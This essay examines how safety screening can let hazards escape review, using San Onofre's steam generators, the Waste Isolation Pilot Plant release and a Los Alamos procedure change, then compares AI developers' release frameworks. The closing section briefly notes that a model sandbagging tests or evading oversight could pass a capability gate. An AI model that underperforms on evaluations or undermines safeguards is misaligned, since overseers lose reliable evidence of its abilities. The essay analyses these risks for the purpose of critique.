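| Do those changes meet criteria 1 to 7? | Not applicable |
| Do they meet criterion 8? | No |

"Not applicable" was the right answer for changes in method, since the guidance requires those to be evaluated only under criterion 8. But no physical change had screened in, so the other seven criteria were never applied to the physical design. As a result, the extra tubes, the new bars and the flow of steam and water around them were not evaluated under the criterion on whether a change makes malfunctions more likely.

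The Inspector General's office asked two NRC branch chiefs with expertise in the rule to read the file. They found, among other problems, that Edison had reanalysed parts of the design to show that those parts still met their requirements. Under the guidance, a change that needs such reanalysis counts as adverse and must go on to evaluation. Edison may therefore have screened out some physical changes that should have been evaluated.

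Three NRC inspectors had a chance to notice this in August and September 2009, around the time installation began at Unit 2. They reviewed 35 items, including the steam generator file, and reported no significant findings. The inspector responsible for the file spent two or three days on it. He had come to the work straight from college, and this was about his second such inspection.

The inspectors also reviewed only eight evaluations and 15 changes that had screened out. At the national average, a plant with two reactors would complete about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings in the three years between inspections.

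### The leak and the closure

Edison finished installing the generators at Unit 2 in April 2010 and at Unit 3 in February 2011. On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received 0.00005 millirem of radiation, one two-millionth of the annual limit.

The damage inside was more serious than the leak. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against one another. Eight failed pressure tests, so they might have burst in some accidents. Two tubes in Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, had similar wear.

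Edison and Mitsubishi traced the wear to fluid-elastic instability, in which fluid flowing past a tube makes it vibrate more and more strongly. The tubes moved in the plane of their U-shaped bends, and the bars did not grip them firmly enough to prevent this movement. Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow, so the generators had much less margin against vibration than the designers expected.

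In October 2012 Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. The NRC was still reviewing the plan on 7 June 2013, when Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The NRC later cited the company for failing to verify the design of the generators, and rated the violation at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance.

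### Did Edison need a licence amendment?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right answer, but it did not conclude that Edison broke the rule by proceeding without a full amendment. The office's staff compared Edison's screening with the updated safety report and counted at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening did not list. Asked about these changes, the NRC replied that some might properly have screened out, but that it lacked the information to tell.

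One change that Edison did list, replacing the stress-analysis program ANSYS with ABAQUS, shows how fine the distinctions can be. The rule requires NRC approval for the "intended" application, but the inspectors who followed up after the leak accepted approval for "similar" ones. Their main example was an analysis of burst pipes at Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas. The NRC's regional office defended this as adequate, but the acting head of the reactor office called the choice of example debatable. The inspectors recorded only a minor violation, for poor documentation.

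The official who was deputy head of the NRC's regional office after the leak told the inquiry that, in hindsight, Edison should have applied for an amendment, because the flow conditions and weak tube supports had more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction. Edison had marked the criterion about such an increase, criterion 2, "not applicable". Some of his colleagues disagreed, or thought it unfair to blame the company for what it had not known at the time.

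The staff's formal position is that no further amendment was necessary. Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC to make Edison apply for one and to suspend its licences until it did. Dean, who headed the reactor office, rejected the request as moot because the reactors could never restart. The first version of his decision, in July 2015, left unclear whether Edison had violated the rule, but the revised version in October held that the company's conclusion was consistent with the rule.

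The October answer is firmer than its evidence supports. It relies heavily on the special inspection team that the NRC sent after the leak. Friends of the Earth (2012) had already objected that the agency was using that team's report to suggest that Edison had followed the licensing procedures, although such teams are not responsible for judging compliance. The NRC's own inspection procedure supports the objection. Dean also acknowledges that the staff decided not to do the further work needed to determine conclusively whether the gaps found by the Inspector General required an amendment. That was a sensible use of inspectors' time with the plant closed, but it means that nobody knows whether the changes Edison left out required one.

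The dispute over missing paperwork can distract from a simpler weakness in the rule, which is that Criterion 8 covers only departures from methods described in the safety report. The report did not describe how the designers of the original generators had modelled the flow of steam and water. A senior inspector told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that Edison could not legally have departed from a method that the report did not contain. Criterion 8 therefore did not apply to the model that turned out to be wrong. Similarly, if the school's form asked only what had changed since last year's form, and last year's form had never mentioned life jackets, the head could leave every jacket at home and truthfully answer "nothing".

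### Would a licence review have caught the fault?

In a licence review, NRC specialists would have compared the application with the agency's written acceptance criteria and asked Edison for more information where they were not satisfied. The public would have had notice of the application and a chance to request a hearing.

Elmo Collins, whom the San Diego broadcaster KPBS identifies as the former regional administrator in the inquiry, thought a review would have made a difference. Given what the NRC knew by then, he called the generators "basically unlicensable". He pointed to the void fraction, the share of the flow that is steam. The design accepted values of up to 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. Collins was confident that a reviewer would have asked why.

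Other senior officials doubted that a review would have found the flaw. The deputy regional administrator at the time of the inquiry said that reviewers might have accepted the output of Edison's model, and would not have found an error in its code, inputs or assumptions. The acting head of the reactor office was not convinced that the supporting analysis would have led reviewers to predict the wear. A deputy executive director took a middle position, saying that a review would have touched on the issues behind the flaw and could have found it.

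Dapas and colleagues argue that the evaluation had no bearing on the cause of the leak. The rule is not a process for checking designs, they say, and nobody could have considered an unrecognised design error when answering the eight criteria. They are right about Edison's answers, since an engineer who trusts a faulty model will honestly say that a malfunction has not become more likely. But other engineers might not have trusted the model, so sending them the design might still have helped.

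There is some evidence that outsiders could find the problem. After the leak, a member of the special inspection team ran an independent model of the generators and noticed inconsistencies with Edison's model. But he already knew the tubes had failed, and the officials who doubted that a licence review would have caught the problem did not expect it to include that kind of check.

Even a perfect record among the other plants that went through licence review would be almost no evidence that review prevents this fault. By 2014, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59 and six had done so after a licence amendment. If one replacement in 53 had the fault, with or without review, the chance that all six reviewed replacements would be free of it would still be (52/53)⁶, or 89%.

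A licence review would probably have raised questions about the flow, because the 95% figure was so unusual. It is much less certain that the reviewers would have pursued those questions far enough to find the modelling error. The officials all formed their opinions after the failure, so those opinions cannot settle the matter. Edison lost one chance to find the fault, though nobody can say how likely it was to succeed.

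### The case for matching effort to risk

San Onofre is one bad case in a process that handles about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. If the NRC spent 40 hours on each, it would need nearly two million hours a year, or about 1,100 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time on changes that could not hurt anyone, leaving fewer people to review the rest. Operators might also put off useful improvements while waiting for approval.

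The former head of the reactor office, who left in 2014, made this case to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. He was responsible for the safety of 100 power reactors with limited staff. A review of 12 years of inspections had found 138 problems with how operators used the rule, none particularly significant for safety. The leak did little harm, because the operators detected it and shut the plant down as intended. In his view, the NRC's job is to protect the public, not to make sure that a company buys good equipment.

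These are strong arguments for having a screen, but the inspection record supports them less than it seems to. The 138 problems are only those that inspectors found in small samples, and the 2009 team looked directly at the San Onofre file and found nothing. Circumstances also helped keep the 2012 release small. Defence in depth worked that day, but one of its barriers was already damaged, and eight tubes later failed their pressure tests.

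The principle that effort should follow risk does not support San Onofre's exemption either. Operators replaced steam generators at 59 plants between 1989 and 2014, or two to three a year. Fully reviewing them would add very little to the NRC's work, and each project involves opening the reactor's cooling system and replacing thousands of tubes that form part of a barrier. Collins suggested removing some design changes from the rule's scope and requiring an amendment for major components of the cooling system. His former deputy noted that only 12 more reactors might still replace their generators.

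The staff decided against changing the rule. Dapas and colleagues reason that it exists to preserve the basis on which the NRC granted a licence, and that this purpose doesn't depend on a change's size or complexity. But size and complexity are still useful warning signs when the people answering the questions may have overlooked something, even though a large change can be harmless and a small one dangerous. The staff accepted part of this point in practice by planning better training for inspectors and considering ways to flag major modifications that experts should inspect before operation.

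### What safe screening requires

Establishing that a change stays within the documented basis for the licence does not justify an early exit from review, because it does not show that a new design works. The rule leaves that to the operator's design checks, so every path through the process depends on them. A form could require evidence of those checks before screening begins, including who verified the supplier's model and against what measurements, which would have concerned the actual fault at San Onofre.

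Screeners also need a complete list of what is changing. An NRC specialist who reviewed Edison's file after the leak checked that the changes listed there appeared in the updated safety report. He did not check whether the file included every change in the report. The Inspector General's staff found the 14 missing methods by making that check.

The description of the existing plant must also be complete, at least for anything that protects people. If it omits a method or component, an answer of "no departure" is meaningless, and it is safer to send the change for review. Keeping the description up to date takes work that people easily put off. The NRC expects its project managers to review operators' updates within 90 days, but they met that deadline for five of the 21 updates in a sample.

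Somebody independent should examine a sample of the changes that screen out, because any mistaken exemptions will be among them. Reviewers need records of why each change was exempted. 10 CFR 50.59 requires operators to keep a written evaluation only for changes that reach the eight criteria, although industry guidance tells them to document their reasons for screening out the others. Reviewers also need enough time and expertise to disagree with the operator. NRC guidance allowed 350 hours for inspecting a steam generator replacement, but the former deputy estimated that only about 60 of those were for the design. Timing also matters, because inspectors often see a change only after the operator has made it.

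The rule may soon become more permissive. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use risk estimates, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that a change increases danger no more than minimally. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators who choose this option would also have to consider defence in depth and safety margins. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis without approval if they had an NRC-approved programme for testing their models. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he expected the final rule to reach the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

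Better estimates of risk could spare reviewers many trivial cases. But an estimate for San Onofre that took its tube failure rate from Mitsubishi's design model would have contained the same error as the design. The requirement to test models addresses the fault more directly, provided it covers suppliers' models and models the safety report never described.

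## Counting a safeguard before the hazard is assessed

A risk estimate can also mislead if it counts protection that nobody has to maintain. Suppose the head teacher rates the lake as low-risk because every child will wear a life jacket. Low-risk trips don't need an equipment list, so the jackets are never listed as required. Next year somebody lends them to the sailing club. The lake is still on file as low-risk, and the form has no question about jackets.

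Safety analysts avoid counting a safeguard too early by first assessing the hazard as if it had none. The result determines which safeguards the site has to protect.

### The hazard on its own

The US Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2014) is a standard for analysing nuclear facilities other than reactors. Analysts take each event that could start an accident, assume that nothing prevents or limits it, and estimate its likelihood and consequences. For radiation, they rate the consequences by dose:

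| Rating | Member of the public at the site boundary | Worker 100 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| High | 25 rem or more | 100 rem or more |
| Moderate | 5 to 25 rem | 25 to 100 rem |
| Low | Less than 5 rem | Less than 25 rem |

For comparison, the annual limit for a member of the public near an American reactor is 0.1 rem.

If this first estimate is high enough, the site needs credited safeguards. A credited safeguard counts in the safety analysis, so the site must keep it working. "Safety class" safeguards protect the public, and "safety significant" ones mainly protect workers. Binding operating rules, called technical safety requirements, can specify when a safeguard must be running and how often staff must test it. Analysts then repeat the estimate with the credited safeguards in place to check whether they are enough.

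In the first estimate, analysts may not count filters, fire sprinklers or an operator who steps in to stop the accident. They also may not count rules and safety programmes, so they cannot, for example, dismiss a large fire on the grounds that the site restricts combustible material. They may dismiss an accident as physically impossible only if the argument does not depend on a safety feature.

The rule has analysts assess a plant without any safeguards, although no site runs that way. Taken literally, it could lead a site to spend heavily on protection against absurd accidents, so the standard allows exceptions. Analysts may assume that a strong container survives a drop if they can show that it would, and they may count a limit on the amount of radioactive material. But the site must protect such assumptions according to their importance. For example, an analyst can rely on a sturdy drum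 only if the site prevents anyone from replacing it unnoticed with a flimsy one.

### How the argument becomes circular

To estimate how much breathable radioactive material escapes, the Department of Energy multiplies five factors:

amount released = M × D × A × R × L.

M is the amount of material present, D is the fraction of it that the accident affects, and A is the fraction of the affected material that becomes airborne. R is the fraction of the airborne material that is fine enough to breathe in, and L is the fraction of this breathable material that gets out of the building. The first estimate must set L to 1, which assumes that all of the breathable airborne material escapes.

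Suppose a building has filters that let through 1% of the material released in an accident. With L at 1, the estimated dose to a worker 100 metres away is 200 rem. This is above the 100 rem threshold, so an analyst who follows the rule credits the filters, then repeats the estimate with L at 0.01 and gets 2 rem.

Another analyst assumes from the start that the filters are running. The first estimate is then 2 rem, which counts as low, so this analyst concludes that no safeguard, including the filters, needs a safety classification. The maintenance department can then switch the filters off without consulting anyone in nuclear safety. If the accident happens while they are off, the worker receives 200 rem instead of the 2 rem estimated in the safety analysis.

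Both analysts may have done their arithmetic correctly, but the second analyst's low estimate ends the review before anyone asks whether the filters need protection. That estimate is correct only while the filters are working, so it can't justify skipping the question.

### A roof fall in five revisions

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository in a salt bed about 655 metres underground, near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It holds waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, mostly from the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites. Workers stack drums of waste in groups of rooms called panels. On 14 February 2014, radioactive material escaped from the mine. The Department of Energy's *Phase 1 Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) covers the first investigation.

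The investigators couldn't enter the mine, so they did not know what had broken open the waste. They presumed that part of the roof or a wall had collapsed, or that a roof bolt had pierced a container. They therefore traced how the plant's safety analysis had treated a roof fall in an active panel, one where workers were still placing waste:

| Revision | Roof fall in an active panel, before safeguards | Status of weekly roof inspections |
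|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (2008 and 2009) | Anticipated, with high consequences for a worker 100 metres away and moderate ones for the public | Required control |
| 2 (January 2011) | No change | Required control |
| 3 (May 2011) | Unlikely | Replaced by an assumption that the mine controls its roof and walls |
| 4 (August 2013) | Not assessed | Still an assumption |

"Anticipated" means more often than once in 100 years, and "unlikely" means between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years.

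Analysts followed the correct order in the first three revisions. They rated a roof fall as anticipated, required weekly inspections, and then concluded that the inspections made a fall unlikely. In Revision 3, the contractor that ran the plant removed the inspections from the required controls and assumed that the mine would comply with federal mining rules, which cover control of the roof and walls. It also changed the initial rating of a fall to unlikely. The analysis therefore kept the benefit of the inspections without requiring them, and no technical safety requirement backed the new assumption.

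Even if the mining rules were still binding, as the contractor could argue, people outside the nuclear safety process check compliance with them, so the analysts who depend on those rules may not hear of a lapse. This risk became real within weeks of the accident, when routine work on the roof and walls stopped for a time because nobody could go underground. The contractor's procedure allowed five days to decide whether new information might undermine the safety analysis. When investigators interviewed the contractor's nuclear safety manager and chief nuclear engineer on 6 March, the two had not started the five-day period and expected to wait until somebody had found the cause of the release.

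In Revision 4, the contractor replaced the scenario of a roof fall in an active panel with one in a closed panel, where the estimated consequences were low for everyone. The contractor's nuclear safety staff later acknowledged that this was an error. Their supporting study still contained the active-panel scenario, in which the roof could fall on 210 drums stacked three high, but they had not copied it into the safety analysis. Somebody could have found the omission by comparing the two documents, just as the Inspector General's staff found the missing methods at San Onofre.

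### Fifteen accidents removed

The supporting study covered more than 650 scenarios. Analysts condensed these to about 150 for the safety analysis, then chose the design-basis accidents from among them. For each design-basis accident, they calculate doses and decide whether the public needs safety class protection. The contractor removed 15 of the original 22 design-basis accidents without a clear justification, and none of the remaining seven applied when the mine was unoccupied, as it was on the night of the release.

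Analysts can sometimes remove an accident from the analysis, since one severe fire can represent several milder ones that need the same safeguards. The Department of Energy's standard allows this, but it requires a separate analysis for an accident that needs different safeguards, even if that accident is less severe. Otherwise, analysts can overlook the safeguards that only that accident requires. A reviewer therefore needs to know which safeguards are needed for each accident that analysts want to remove.

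The contractor also changed its dose calculations to assume that every underground release would last two hours, although explosions and spills happen almost instantly. The changes together reduced the estimated dose to a worker 100 metres away by a factor of about 2.6. The investigators found no justification for the two-hour assumption, and the actual release appears to have been short.

The Department of Energy's field office in Carlsbad had approved each revision. Its reviewers had questioned some of the major changes, but the written replies did not explain why the changes were sound. The reviewers missed the change in the roof-fall scenario. The employee who led the reviews also oversaw radiation protection, and after 2010 the senior advisers who signed the approvals were not qualified in nuclear safety.

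The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Requirements Table* (2015) dates the current standard to 12 November 2014, nine months after the accident, and the last change to the earlier edition to March 2006. The investigators found that treating the mining rules as a starting assumption also conflicted with the earlier guidance. According to the department's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 FAQs* (2026), the new edition clarifies how to assess hazards with and without safeguards. The department had committed to a revision after a recommendation from its safety board in 2010, so the revision was not simply a response to the accident.

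### Filters that nobody had to keep running

The mine normally discharged its air unfiltered. A monitor in the exhaust tunnel measured airborne radioactivity, and if it detected a release, the ventilation system sent the air through filters on the surface. The monitor and filters formed one protective layer, because filtering started only if the monitor's alarm triggered it or somebody switched it on by hand.

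Analysts had never credited the filters. Until 2008 the underground ventilation was classified as safety significant because it directed air away from workers. That year the contractor downgraded it to "balance of plant", the lowest classification, which the monitors also had. Analysts reasoned that weekly inspections would prevent a large roof fall and that the other possible releases were small. By Revision 4 they did not even list the monitors and filters among the available safeguards.

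The roof-fall revisions don't fully explain why the filters lacked credit. The filters already lacked it in Revisions 0 and 1, when analysts still assessed the roof fall without safeguards and reached a high estimate. The mistake at that stage was to accept one preventive measure in place of the filters. Revision 3 made that mistake harder to notice, because a roof fall no longer looked likely enough to prompt questions about the filters.

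Because the monitors had no classification, staff could take them out of service without approval from nuclear safety specialists. On 5 February 2014, a salt-hauling truck caught fire underground. From 6 February until 7:05 p.m. on 10 February, a standing order to operators allowed the mine to run unfiltered ventilation without a working monitor. During that time, the main way to discover a release was to collect air samples, daily from one station and weekly from another. The contractor's nuclear safety group was not required to review the order and did not do so.

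This was a bypass failure. The order removed the only layer between an underground release and the open air, and it took effect even though nobody responsible for that layer had examined the consequences. It expired about four days before the accident. The investigators concluded that a release while the order was in force would have been worse for workers and people off-site.

### The leak around the filters

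At 11:14 p.m. on 14 February, the only monitor in service underground sounded an alarm, and the ventilation system switched to the filters. Eleven people were on the surface and nobody was in the mine.

The filters worked well, but contaminated air could bypass them through a path the plant had kept so that it could use the same fans for unfiltered ventilation. Two dampers (movable plates inside the duct) were supposed to close this path during filtering. Their design allowed them to leak up to 1,000 cubic feet of air per minute, out of the roughly 60,000 the fan moved. Even if the dampers performed as designed, up to about one-sixtieth of the air could therefore go unfiltered.

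Staff had tested the filters in May 2013 against a limit of 0.05% getting through each of the two stages. Air passing through both should therefore retain no more than

0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025

of its radioactive particles, or one part in four million. From air samples, the investigators estimated that about one part in 200 actually escaped. That is 20,000 times as much, and nearly all of it came through the dampers. A perfect filter test revealed little about the layer as a whole, because it did not include the path around the filters.

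The lack of a safety classification helps explain why the weakness lasted. Dampers in a credited system would have had to meet the nuclear industry's ventilation code. The plant could have eliminated the path when it added larger fans, but changes to uncredited equipment received less scrutiny. Salt buildup also made the dampers less effective.

The consequences were fairly small. Twenty-one workers tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and the release was below the federal guidelines for the public. A defender of the old classification could correctly point out that the uncredited equipment detected the release and captured about 99.5% of it, which shows that a filter can work without being credited.

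But the result depended heavily on luck. According to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015), the monitor had failed a test on 10 February and returned to service only on 12 February. Employees also told investigators that staff sometimes delayed tests because they feared equipment would fail and stop work. The fan needed for filtering had lost its automatic control, so somebody had to open its damper by hand, and an operator happened to be nearby. Within half an hour of the alarm, the control room had disabled the monitor because it appeared faulty. The investigators roughly estimated that up to 200 times as much radioactive material could have left the mine if the filters had been off.

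### No roof had fallen

A second investigation began when people could enter the mine again. According to the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release*, inspections on 30 April 2014 suggested that fire had played a part. *Report faults management at Los Alamos and DOE for nuclear waste accident* (Kramer, 2015) describes the investigators' conclusion that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had mixed organic material with nitrate salts in the waste. The ignitable mixture reacted and burst the container. More than a year after the accident, the plant was still closed.

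The missing roof-fall scenario therefore played no part in the drum bursting, and neither better inspections of the mine's roof nor better filters would have prevented it. But filters capture particles whatever released them. If analysts had credited the filters because of a possible roof fall, the same filters would also have protected against a chemical reaction that the analysts had not foreseen. A layer that limits harm has this advantage over one that prevents a particular cause, such as the weekly inspections, which could protect only against a roof fall.

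The first investigation concluded that keeping the radioactive material in would have required a robust, tested and well-maintained ventilation system as well as proper analysis. Crediting the filters would have created a duty to provide such a system, but someone would still have had to fulfil that duty.

### Who checks a "no"

The Energy Department's counterpart to 10 CFR 50.59 is the unreviewed safety question process. When a contractor wants to change equipment or a procedure, a trained evaluator decides whether the change falls outside the approved safety analysis. If it does, the department must approve the change first; otherwise, the contractor can go ahead.

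At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 20 people were qualified to make these determinations, five of them in the nuclear safety group. The contractor's procedure allowed a "no" answer to take effect without review by that group, by the plant's nuclear review board or by its chief nuclear engineer. The Department of Energy's investigators objected that the safety analysts, who knew the assumptions behind the analysis best, might never see the decision.

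The rule was lopsided because it sent the harmless mistakes to the experts and kept the dangerous ones away from them. Suppose evaluators consider 100 changes, ten of which need the department's approval, and they are wrong one time in ten:

| | Evaluator answers "yes" | Evaluator answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Change needs approval | 9 | 1 |
| Change does not need approval | 9 | 81 |

If experts review only the 18 "yes" answers, they can correct the nine unnecessary ones and save some paperwork. They will miss the mistake that matters because it is among the 82 changes they don't see, and better training wouldn't help them catch it.

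The work after the accident included an example of a weak "no". On 6 March the contractor sealed the leaking dampers with foam. Its determination for that job was negative, but the first version gave too little detail about the type of foam and its hazards. The investigators also found that the revised version did not address whether the foam could overheat and start a fire that damaged the contaminated filters. A very similar determination covered a second foam, used between the dampers. On 8 March that foam overheated, reddish-brown vapour came out of the duct, and the contractor called emergency staff.

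Expert review of every "no" would have taken little work here. The plant completed only 15 to 30 determinations a year, so the nuclear safety group would have had to read one every two to four weeks. A site with thousands of changes might have to check a sample instead.

The investigators thought 15 to 30 was surprisingly low for such a facility, which suggests that some changes never reached an evaluator. Reviewing the negative answers would not have found those changes. The nuclear safety group generally saw standing orders only if somebody had already decided the process applied, so the order of 6 February could also have escaped a stricter review of determinations.

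### The change of absorbent at Los Alamos

Los Alamos used the same process for the procedure that led to the burst drum. Workers repackaged waste containing nitrate salts and soaked up the liquid with an absorbent. Nitrate salts are oxidisers, which help other materials burn, so the absorbent must not be a fuel. At some point the written procedure began to specify organic kitty litter, which can burn.

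The laboratory hired three outside experts to find out how this had happened. In Longenecker & Associates' *Independent Review Team Report Regarding Uncemented Nitrate Waste* (2014), they describe several checks that could have stopped the change:

- The laboratory's own waste rules prohibited biodegradable absorbents.
- The procedure had told workers to stop if a liquid was potentially corrosive, or if they saw a reaction after adding it to the absorbent. A procedure writer deleted both steps without consulting a relevant specialist.
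- An environmental specialist reviewed the procedure up to its 19th revision. The operations manager did not involve that person in later revisions, which introduced the organic litter and removed the check for corrosive liquid.
- Evaluators gave a negative answer for every revision. They reasoned that the changes created no accident beyond those in the safety analysis, but did not compare them with that document's restrictions on nitrate salts and oxidisers.
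- In July 2012 the official responsible for the facility's operations approved the plan for this waste without formally reviewing the negative determination.

No chemist reviewed the change. The operations manager chose which specialists to consult, but did not know enough chemistry to recognise that a chemist was needed. The review team found that specialists' involvement had depended less on one person's judgement earlier in the process, but by the time of the change they had to be invited.

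Workers at Los Alamos mixed organic litter with acidic waste for about 15 months, although managers there collectively had the knowledge needed to stop it. Senior managers knew enough chemistry to see the danger but were unaware of the mixing, while the managers closest to the work knew about it but did not recognise it as a problem.

Additional oversight did not make up for this. Managers made more than 172 visits to the waste programme's workplaces between March 2011 and February 2014, but fewer than a tenth were to the building where the drums were repackaged. The subcontractor's daily inspections, like those by the laboratory and the state regulator, covered drum storage, labels and records. All three therefore left the same gap, and another set of inspectors using the same checklist would have added almost nothing.

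Longenecker & Associates relied partly on interviews after the accident, when managers had reasons to blame others. However, documents show the deleted steps and the missing chemist, so the main finding does not depend on anyone's memory. A rule requiring a chemist's signature for every change of material would have taken the decision away from the operations manager, whether the evaluator answered "yes" or "no".

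## What AI release rules ask first

At Los Alamos, a rule requiring a chemist's signature for every change of material would have worked even if nobody suspected danger, but AI developers' release rules mostly depend on somebody finding the danger first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask what harm a model could do, and the answer determines how closely they must examine its safeguards.

Such rules are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of ability at which it could cause severe harm, the developer must have suitable safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

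### The case for starting with capability

A model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need a filter for weapon requests. Skipping the later layers is therefore safe for a particular harm if the answer to the capability question is truly "no".

The order also avoids the mistake at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where analysts counted a safeguard before they had assessed the hazard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers measure the hazard using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and give it the best tools available. The Department of Energy's analysts similarly start by assuming that all the breathable material escapes.

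Safeguards can also disrupt users' work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. If OpenAI put the same checks around every small model, users would face that disruption for little gain in safety.

### OpenAI's gate

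When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it still used version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

The framework tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. High capability generally calls for safeguards before release, and Critical capability calls for them during development too. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Written out in order, the gate has five questions:

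| Question | Early exit | What the exit leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this deployment? | If it has no "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed | Capability and safeguards |
| If this is an update, is it a significant change? | If the earlier reports still apply and capability has not risen unexpectedly | Any safeguard that the update weakened |
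| Has the model crossed a threshold? | If automated tests stay below set levels and the group recommends "no further action" | Safeguards against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model itself |
| Do the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk? | None; the group can ask for more evidence, more safeguards or different conditions | |
| Does the leadership approve? | None, but it may decide without the group | The group's review, if the leadership acts alone |

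OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI can hardly identify such updates without testing them, and the tests come later in the gate. Under a footnote, a model adapted from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for a compressed copy but riskier for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material, because someone could choose material that teaches the dangerous skill.

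Before any model reaches the gate, OpenAI also selects which abilities to track. An ability qualifies only if it meets five criteria, including that evaluators can measure it. Two abilities that could defeat the gate itself are on a separate research list: sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked area, so a model that was good at evading oversight but below every threshold could pass the gate without such a report.

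A model that exits early under one document might still have its protective layers examined under another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also covers manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

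OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on every release, and the board of directors can reverse it. The framework also has one explicit exception, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

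### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) works largely by the calendar. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. These are the main questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model public, or an internal one whose risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report? | The next Risk Report must cover it | The policy requires no report on it |
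| Is a new public model "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks Anthropic has publicly analysed? | Anthropic must publish a separate analysis | The model waits for the next regular report |
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | The report discusses whether Anthropic meets the matching safety standard | The report still assesses the risk that remains after safeguards |
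| Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve | They have no case for going ahead |
| Does the case rely heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve | The two officers' approval is enough |

A "no" to the question about significantly greater capability delays the published analysis of a public model but doesn't cancel it. The delay can last about seven months, because a Risk Report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date misses the report, and the next one may be six months away. The model's safeguards can still be in place during that time. For models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic has committed to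 maintain filters, access controls and testing for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

Anthropic has published more than this trigger requires. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes risk evaluations, although the company judged the model no more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, but according to its *System Card* (2026), testers found that its alignment risk, while very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. They would have missed this change if the gate had covered only the most capable models.

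Anthropic has weakened the "then" part of its if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. It still commits to delaying a very capable model in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

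Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which it found too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. An argument can cover new threats that an old list would omit. But a missing item is much harder to spot in an argument than on a list, and METR's reviewers had to check 186 pages of reasoning.

Those reviewers were external, which the policy rarely requires. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if both a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request one.

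### Google DeepMind's gate

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also starts from capability levels. The company's summary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* implies this order:

1. Is this one of the company's most advanced models? If not, the framework's tests and mitigations may not apply.
2. Has the model attained a listed capability level? The company looks for this throughout a model's life, so a significant change after release should not escape notice. If the answer is "no", nothing triggers the mitigation plan.
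3. Do the mitigations deal with the severe risks?
4. Should outsiders take part? The company involves them "where required or appropriate".

The company prepares its mitigation plans in advance, for use "when such capability levels are attained". This lets it act sooner after finding a danger, but the plans still don't take effect if a model's dangerous ability goes undetected.

The summary does not name anyone who can grant an exception. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement, partly because of its higher security standard. But it finds the governance section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

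### When the capability test misses something

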